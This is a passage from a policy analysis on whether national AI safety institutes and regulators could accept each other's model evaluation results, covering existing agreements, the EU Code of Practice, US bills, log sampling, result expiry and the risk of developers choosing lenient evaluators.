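Some would say AI evaluators should not hurry to fill these gaps, because early standards would fix weak methods in place. Much in the history of AI testing supports this view. If evaluators had agreed to cap network attack tests at 10 million tokens, every model AISI tested would have failed "The Last Ones", and accredited laboratories would have kept certifying those failures. A coding standard might likewise have locked in SWE-bench Verified, even though its answers had leaked. A published method also gives developers something to train for, a problem that pesticide testing does not have.

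Laboratories that have paid for accreditation have a reason to resist new methods, and regulators may keep requiring an old test for years if the law names it.

Correia de Brito and colleagues observe that regulators become less willing to change their positions once a field is well established, and suggest that countries try to agree on common standards while a field is new. By 1998, the FDA and its European counterparts each had a mature system to defend. AI institutes so far have few laws and little equipment built around their own methods, but they will accumulate more each year they work separately, making agreement harder.

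The OECD avoided much of this conflict by keeping its rules for laboratories separate from its test methods. It has revised its principles of good laboratory practice once since 1981, in 1997, but has amended its test guidelines almost every year. AI evaluators could make the same split. They already know enough to agree on rules that would have been as useful for testing GPT-4 as they are for GPT-6.2 Astra. Under these rules, an evaluator would write its plan first, record every departure from it, keep the logs and have someone outside the team check them.

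Token budgets, scaffolds and tasks would belong in the part that changes, and even yearly amendments would be too slow for some of them. The April finding on Cooling Tower held for about a month. If an institute accepted a result produced by last year's approved method, the test would be well documented but might no longer show what a current model can do.

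## Agreements under which AI evaluators could accept each other's results

None of the main agreements on AI testing requires one evaluator to accept another's result. If the institute had passed AISI's April finding on Cooling Tower to the energy ministry, it would have done so at its own risk. Another country's institute could have ignored the same finding without breaking any commitment.

### What the institutes have promised each other

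The Network has the most members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It grew out of the Seoul Statement of 2024, in which governments promised "interoperability" between their institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the statement didn't define specific goals or mechanisms. Members have since run three joint exercises and written one guidance document. This work helps them test in similar ways, but each member still decides alone what to do with the others' results.

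UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the Network's members agreed when they met in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed, for example, that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, and that reports should explain each evaluation separately. They didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be or what information evaluators should share. They would have to settle both before anyone could promise to accept a report. Members also have national interests to protect. NIST wrote in February 2026 that, alongside promoting good measurement, CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

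The US and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* includes commitments to a common approach to testing, information sharing and at least one joint test of a public model, but no duty to accept each other's results. The two countries' AI safety institutes later jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. Joint tests avoid the question of whether one institute should accept the other's results, because staff from both take part.

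An agreement also needs a developer that will give both institutes access to its models. Stan reports that in September 2026 the White House asked to test new American models before Britain did, and that a senior official told Politico this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, offering it only to American organisations at first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

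Britain's newer agreement with Canada does mention recognition. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will work on interoperable standards to enable recognition of "appropriate AI security practices". Recognising a practice, such as a way of protecting model weights, is a much smaller step than accepting a finding. The countries also promise to exchange evaluation methods and explore coordinating some tests.

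CAISI's agreements are with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI therefore has results that many other institutes would want, but an institute in another country isn't a party to these agreements and has no claim to those results.

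### Who may evaluate under the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on outside evaluators. A provider that signs the Code must test its model for each systemic risk and have qualified independent evaluators do so too. It can skip the independent tests if the model counts as similarly safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

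The provider chooses the evaluator. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect the provider's secrets. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve evaluators beforehand or limit the choice to European evaluators. A provider could therefore hire an American organisation such as METR, and its evaluation could count towards the requirement.

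The AI Office could still disagree with METR. It can run its own evaluation under the AI Act or appoint independent experts to run one. But the Code sets criteria for judging a result, whoever produced it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's guidance document, notes that evaluations under the Code must show internal validity (the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain it again).

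### Laws that will produce more reports

American states have mostly regulated what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an audit, so neither needs rules on who may carry one out or whether a foreign audit counts.

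Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful they are to a foreign institute will depend on what the auditors do. An auditor could confirm that a company fully followed its own safety framework without rerunning any tests. The energy ministry would learn very little from such an audit about whether a model can attack a power grid.

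*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress was considering in early December. A weaker draft by Anthropic leaked in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the draft's terms.

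| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block a model that seems too dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
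| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require verification organisations to have a licence, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A foreign institute could then consult a list of approved evaluators, as toy importers can. The SAFE AI Act wouldn't need such a list for its main tests, because the government would run them itself.

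Hashim and colleagues mention no way for a British or European test to count under any of the three bills. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the act covered any developer in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A European company selling such a model in America might therefore have to pay for an American verification after an outside evaluator had already tested the model for the EU. Duplication is also likely within the US, because none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. A developer could need both a federal audit and an Illinois one.

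### Recognition between the EU and Britain

The most specific proposal for recognition between two AI testing bodies is in *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief about the EU AI Office and AISI published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The brief sorts possible joint work into four levels: collaboration on a shared problem, coordination to make separate work fit together, communication without expecting the other side to change what it does, and separation.

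Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the British and EU bodies recognise each other's evaluation results and align how they measure risk, so that each can recognise the other's measurements. Each side would set its own thresholds. Britain and the EU could then accept the same estimate of a model's hacking ability but disagree about whether it was too high, much as countries do with pesticide data under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system.

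Under the brief's proposal, sensitive work such as pre-release tests for national security threats would stay separate, because sharing such information more widely than necessary gives attackers more chances to steal it. Proprietary data would also stay with whoever holds it. The proposed joint evaluations therefore cover models already on the market, which leaves out much of AISI's most important work. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a memorandum of understanding as a starting point, but they don't work out what a report would have to contain or what would happen if an accepted result proved wrong.

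When the brief appeared in March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. By July the AI Office was one of three Network members running the hacking tests in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The gap in experience has probably narrowed, but only the AI Office is a regulator. If an AISI result could lead to a European fine, developers would have a reason to stop giving AISI access to their models. The AI Office could reduce this risk by using AISI's results to decide what to investigate and gathering its own evidence before penalising anyone.

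### Terms for a first agreement

If our institute and AISI want to sign a first agreement, they should probably begin by accepting each other's data and leave conclusions for later. The institute would accept AISI's finding that the model failed ten times under the stated conditions, and would decide for itself what to tell the ministry. Two governments with different attitudes to risk could then use the same test. However, data and judgement are harder to separate in AI than in chemistry, because the data depend partly on the evaluator's choice of prompts and budget. A small institute may also lack the staff to interpret the data, but it could ask AISI for an interpretation without promising to adopt it.

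Automated capability tests are the easiest to start with, since they are the only kind the Network's guidance covers and they take little effort to repeat. NAAIMES recommends always scoring outputs the same way, but accepts that different models may need different prompts to perform at their best. The agreement could likewise fix the scoring rules and leave elicitation to the evaluator. But an agreement limited to these tests would exclude results on agents attacking networks, which a ministry worried about its power grid needs. It might also give the tests more weight than they deserve, since NAAIMES warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. AISI reports that the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, so the two institutes could add agentic tests once it is published.

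The institute should also insist on the raw logs and the right to repeat a sample of the runs. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks involves 355 runs, so a tenth is about 36. If AISI had misrecorded a tenth of all the runs, 36 randomly chosen logs would include at least one error about 98% of the time. Repeating those 36 runs would cost only about $360, but the institute would learn less from it. If the two evaluators got different outcomes on a fifth of the runs, 36 repeats would be enough to detect a gap between their success rates only if it were at least about 21 percentage points. For a simulated network that AISI ran ten times, a tenth is one run, which is too few to check the result.

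The objection to sharing logs is that they can contain working attacks and a developer's secrets. A right to repeat a test is also useless if the developer won't provide the model. The developer should therefore sign the agreement too, and promise to give both institutes the same snapshot of the model for a fixed period. If the developer refuses, the institutes will know before they rely on each other's results that nobody can check them.

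Accepted results should expire when the model changes, as the April result on Cooling Tower should have done. But developers update models so often that a strict rule could leave the institutes with almost no valid results. If an evaluator found that a model had a skill, the institutes could assume that its successor had it too until someone showed otherwise. A null result should expire with each new version, and perhaps after six months even if the model hasn't changed, because scaffolds improve.

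Either institute should be able to withdraw its acceptance of the other's results. The American toy regulator needed that power when Chinese laboratories falsified reports. However, governments might withdraw acceptance because of a trade dispute, or never withdraw it because doing so would embarrass an ally. It would help if an institute could reject one result or one type of test without ending the whole agreement. An institute that withdraws acceptance, even of a single result, should have to give the other its reasons and notify everyone who received the results.

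A common report format would make all these terms easier to apply. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, partly for this purpose. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes plans for open specifications that would make evidence from one assessment reusable in others. Developers know a lot about what the format needs, but they have an interest in how demanding it is, so the institutes should decide for themselves which facts a report must include.

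### Whether one accepted test is enough

Access to unreleased models is scarce, and duplicate tests use it up. If a developer offers two weeks in total, two institutes that both want to run a full hacking evaluation get a week each. Thurnherr and colleagues propose clear policies on who evaluates which systems, which would let each institute do one thorough evaluation. But everyone would then depend on a single evaluator for each system, as foreign aviation regulators depended on the FAA for the 737 MAX.

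Which risk is greater depends on how similar the evaluators are. Suppose an evaluator with two weeks has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous skill, and one with a week has a 45% chance. If two evaluators with a week each miss things for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss the skill is 0.45<sup>2</sup>, or about 20%, so splitting the time is better than giving it all to one. If they use the same scaffold and always miss the same things, the chance stays at 45% and the second evaluation adds nothing. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest duplicating interpretation, with both institutes interpreting a result separately when the methods are uncertain.

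If a ministry plans to act on a null result, it seems worth paying for a second evaluator with its own methods. A positive result usually doesn't need a second test.

Developers could also take advantage of an acceptance agreement by choosing the most lenient evaluator. The advocacy group Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Competition may lower prices and bring in new evaluators, but the evaluators' customers are the companies they examine. If four licensed evaluators would catch a serious problem 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, one assigned at random would catch it 70% of the time. A developer that knew their records and wanted an easy pass would choose the one with the 40% rate.

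Letting developers choose their own evaluators is riskier when countries recognize each other's results, because the most lenient evaluator in any member country can then clear a model for all of them. In the same way, a single certificate let PIP sell its breast implants across the EU. Licensing evaluators sets a minimum standard, but developers can still choose one that barely meets it. An agreement could instead cover only evaluations that a member institute commissioned or ran itself. That would exclude some good work that developers paid for, though institutes could still consider it as evidence without having to accept its results.

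Some national security findings may never be shareable. CAISI can test models in classified environments, and Britain and Canada plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. Six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the most alarming results stay within the alliance, those six members could conclude that models are safer than they are.

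An evaluator with a secret finding could withdraw an earlier reassuring result if the agreement exempted it from giving reasons. The notice would reveal that someone had probably found something, and the receiving institute couldn't tell a real discovery from a political gesture. But even without knowing how an attack works, the ministry could stop telling grid operators that a model can't carry it out.
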